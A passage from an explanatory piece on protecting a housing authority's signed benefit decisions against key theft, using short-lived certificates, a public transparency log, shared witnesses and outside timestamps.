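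The key stolen in June 2027 would then have been useless after ten minutes. The thief could instead have stolen the credentials that the benefit software uses to identify itself, and requested new certificates until September. But he couldn't have dated anything before June, and reviewers would have accepted his signatures only if they appeared in the public log. The authority could have listed every signature in its name and picked out those without a package.

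This moves the trust to whoever checks identities, issues the certificates and runs the log. A dishonest issuer could give anyone a certificate in the housing authority's name. The log would reveal it, but only to someone who reads the log, and small offices are the least likely to do so. A charity or an auditor could monitor it for many authorities at once. Because the log is public, it should hold only digests, with salts where someone could guess the contents. It will still show how many decisions an authority signs and when.

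Small authorities can avoid some of this concentration by acting as witnesses for each other. A witness needs only a cheap device, so 15 neighbouring authorities could each run a witness and require signatures from 10 of them on every checkpoint. They would need to use different suppliers and administrators, or one break-in could compromise them all.

An authority with a very small budget should start by getting outside timestamps on an hourly root and giving each claimant a full copy of the package, with its token and proof. Neither measure requires special hardware. In the example, the two together would protect every package created before the theft, even if the signing key were kept in an ordinary file.
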